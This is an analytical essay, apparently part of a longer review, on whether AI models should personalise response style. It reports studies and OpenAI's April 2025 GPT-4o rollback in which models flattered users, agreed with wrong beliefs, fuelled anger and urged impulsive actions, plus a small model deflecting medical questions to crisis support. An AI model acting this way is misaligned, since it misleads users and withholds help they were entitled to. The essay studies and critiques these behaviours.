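There are good reasons to expect people to prefer personalised responses. Every answer has a length and a tone, so a preference about either could apply to almost any request, whereas a user's job or travel plans matter only occasionally. A model can also follow a style preference without mentioning the user, so the personalisation is less likely to seem intrusive.

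There is little direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues' main results combine style preferences, such as "prefers bullet points", with facts about the user, such as "is a Java developer". OP-Bench and PersistBench mostly concern interests, beliefs and facts. In the memory study, headings and length predicted people's choices better than the use of memory did, so presentation does matter to users. But this was a general preference for longer answers with more headings, and it doesn't show whether one person's taste carries over from one request to another.

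Style preferences can also depend on the task, so a system may wrongly shorten an answer about code because the user prefers short answers to other questions. This error is harder to spot than a misplaced fact, such as a mention of the user's dog in an answer about taxes, because the user may simply think the model is bad at explaining code.

An extension of the memory study could settle the question. For each query, the same model would write four answers: a generic one, one that uses facts about the participant, one in the participant's preferred style, and one in another participant's preferred style. Participants would judge the answers without being told which was which, on kinds of request that weren't used to learn their preferences. If they preferred their own style to the other person's, their taste would have carried over to new kinds of request. If they liked both styles equally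 and better than the generic answer, the developer should change the default style for everyone.

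## Does the preferred style serve the user, and who should set it?

Even if people reliably preferred answers in their own style, those answers could serve them badly. Readers can tell at once whether an answer is too long or too cold for them, but they have much more trouble telling whether it contains an error or its advice will work. Some popular styles make errors harder to notice, and training a model to write in a style people like can also change the content of its answers.

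### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take work to check, while a refusal is obvious.

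In a second experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. The instruction could also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

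Assertive wording can mislead more readers even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error, and readers catch half the errors in cautious answers but only a quarter in assertive ones. Then 10% of cautious answers leave readers with a false belief, compared with 15% of assertive ones.

Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, so training a policy with a reward model based on such ratings could make its wording more confident. The correlation doesn't prove that confident wording raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

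Later experiments found similar effects from features that look like evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews these experiments and reports that explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help readers identify incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that users' confidence depends mainly on presentation, a stronger claim than these experiments support.

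*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researching products with an LLM-based search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low. But it also warns that relying too little on correct answers can do as much harm. More hedging is therefore not a general remedy. Answers serve readers best when they sound as certain as the evidence justifies, but readers' ratings can't teach a model to do this if readers don't notice its errors.

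### Training models to be warm

Assertive wording affects how readers judge an answer. Warmth may also affect whether the answer is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in four steps:

1. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts and meaning the same.
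3. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses. The models ranged from Llama 8B to GPT-4o.
4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions and compared their error rates.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract must describe the worse cases. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote besides the question.

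| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The last two rows show sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Warm models were more likely than the originals to agree with a user who was wrong. They also made errors when the user had stated no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint of the same study, includes some of their answers. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama 70B replied that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

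Four checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer answers had slightly fewer errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
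- Three of the models went through the same training with responses rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The third check is the most informative. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any facts that GPT-4o lost when it made the warm responses would therefore be missing from both sets, so lost facts can't explain why only the warm models got worse.

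However, the rewriting instructions covered more than a friendly tone. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and offer reassurance. The models may have learned to reassure people, which can easily turn into agreeing with them. A model trained only to use contractions and a relaxed vocabulary might not have the same problem.

### Is warmth to blame?

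In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the study needed another control, in which models train on the original responses with no change of tone. They ran this control on three small models, using about ten times as many conversations from the same source. They trained other copies on warm responses, or on responses whose tone suited the subject. The table averages the change in accuracy over the three models.

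| Test | Original responses | Warm responses | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points | −8.0 points |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.3 points |

Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm responses lowered the average score on each of the three tests by no more than about one point.

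The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical tests, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words. A model that picks from a list has little opportunity to comfort the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on a multiple-choice test. The models differed in size too. The cold control used GPT-4o and two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion. Fine-tuning of any kind may harm small models more.

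Shi and colleagues also found that warmth can make a model less honest and less accurate. One of their tests measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Training on the 4,803 examples lowered honesty on this test by an average of 15 points when the responses were warm, but raised it by 2 points when their tone suited the subject. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided the loss.

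Warmth therefore probably makes open-ended answers less accurate, but the size of the effect depends on the training data and on whether the model is always warm. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, which may separate tone from content better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it pleased users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

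The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and a reward based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. If that weight falls to 55%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.125. Training then favours flattery, even though each reward still gives the answers the same scores.

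OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone, but no test before deployment specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

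A user trial that measures preference can't detect sycophancy if people enjoy it, and a larger trial would only measure the same preference more precisely. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a study in which participants preferred sycophantic models, even when those models gave bad advice, to franker ones. Sycophantic advice could also make people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right.

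After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they first liked, but it helps less with errors they never discover.

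### A default, a setting or a profile

OpenAI also acknowledged in its earlier account that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Users could already give ChatGPT custom instructions, and OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities. A developer can set the style for everyone, let each user choose it, or have the system infer it from each user's behaviour. Most products can combine these three approaches, each of which has different weaknesses.

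| | Developer's default | User's setting | Inferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for the user | None | Finding the setting and knowing what to choose | Little or none |
| Typical error | Wrong for people with unusual tastes | Same style for tasks that need different ones | One request mistaken for a lasting taste |
| Transparency | Good if the developer publishes it | Good | Poor unless users can read and correct it |
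| Risk of sycophancy | Affects everyone, so people notice it | Users may choose agreement without realising it | Can grow separately for each user |

Effort matters because few people may bother to change a setting. Suppose the default suits 60% of users, and a quarter of the rest change it. Then 30% of users get the wrong style instead of 40%. A profile that is right for 80% of users lowers that to 20%, but, as with profiles based on a few choices, many of its errors may affect people whom the default already suited.

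A profile learned from clicks would have the same weakness as the GPT-4o update, and it could be harder to detect. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days, when everyone was using the same model. If a system became more flattering only for people who reward flattery, each of them would see a different version, and those affected most would be the least likely to complain. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

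A setting is safer in one respect, because people can choose it when they aren't upset or in a hurry. But they may not know its other effects, and someone who picks a friendly personality is unlikely to expect more medical errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, accuracy with users who stated wrong beliefs fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

Defaults are easiest to examine when the developer publishes them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. An earlier version, summarised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a warm and empathetic default style and gave guidance on formatting. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of the detailed style guidance.

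According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. On paper, this moves some of the control over style from a written default to the model's judgment about each user.

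This suits people whose needs vary from task to task, but it makes the model harder to check. An outsider can compare an answer with a published rule about bullet points much more easily than they can establish whether the model correctly judged what one person wanted. The new Spec keeps a rule against telling people what they want to hear. However, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

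Mowshowitz also argues that some of the retired material, including guidance to love humanity and be curious, is too important for OpenAI to treat as a stylistic preference. The same post contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. On that approach, warmth is part of how the model should treat people, so a developer can't just leave it to a setting. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

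### Can style vary while the facts stay fixed?

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can manipulate people and trap them in filter bubbles. To address this, she proposes bounded personalisation, which lets style vary but keeps safety rules the same for everyone. Citing Kirk and colleagues, she also argues that adapting to users respects their right to define their own preferences instead of imposing the dominant norms on them.

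This approach lets a developer test the fixed rules once for all users, and users don't have to justify wanting short sentences or no headings. It also fits the evidence that models can be warm about feelings and direct about facts. On this view, the warmth experiments reveal a flaw in a training method that better training data can fix.

The opposing view is that nobody can cleanly separate matters of taste from matters of truth. Tone affects both what a model asserts and what readers believe, so a preference about tone can weaken a rule about truth. Gârbacea herself considers it legitimate for some people to prefer answers that acknowledge uncertainty and for others to prefer confident assertions. But removing "probably" from a claim changes the claim, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that readers would then miss more of its errors.

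A user who has had a headache for three days might ask the model to be blunt and just say that it's nothing. Supporters of bounded personalisation would let the user choose the blunt style, but would have the model give reassurance only as far as it is true, because reassurance is a claim about the user's health. If the user mentions no other symptoms, a suitable answer might be: "It's probably nothing serious. Get urgent medical help if it came on suddenly, or with fever, a stiff neck, confusion or weakness."

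That takes 21 words and doesn't lecture the user, so the fixed rules leave plenty of room for style. It also fits the new Spec, because the user learns the warning signs and remains free to ignore them. Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, without treating its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision.

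The request also shows why the rule can't be based on users' approval. Suppose one in 200 people who ask this has a serious illness. If the model tells all 200 that it's nothing, it is right about 199 of them. The person who is ill may also click thumbs-up, because they give feedback before they are diagnosed, and then all the feedback would favour leaving out the warning.

Warmth creates a further problem, because the person asking is probably worried. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page for the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the idea, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". Too much caution also fails a worried user. When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical questions, the original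 Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering.

The opposing view is right that keeping the same facts in every version may not be enough. A reader of the blunt answer might remember "nothing serious" and forget the rest, while a reader of a longer, gentler one might never reach the warning. Developers can test for this by giving people the same medical information in different styles, then asking how likely they think a serious illness is and when they would seek help. If one style makes people less likely to recognise an emergency, it fails to convey the substance of the answer, and the developer should change it even if its readers like it best.
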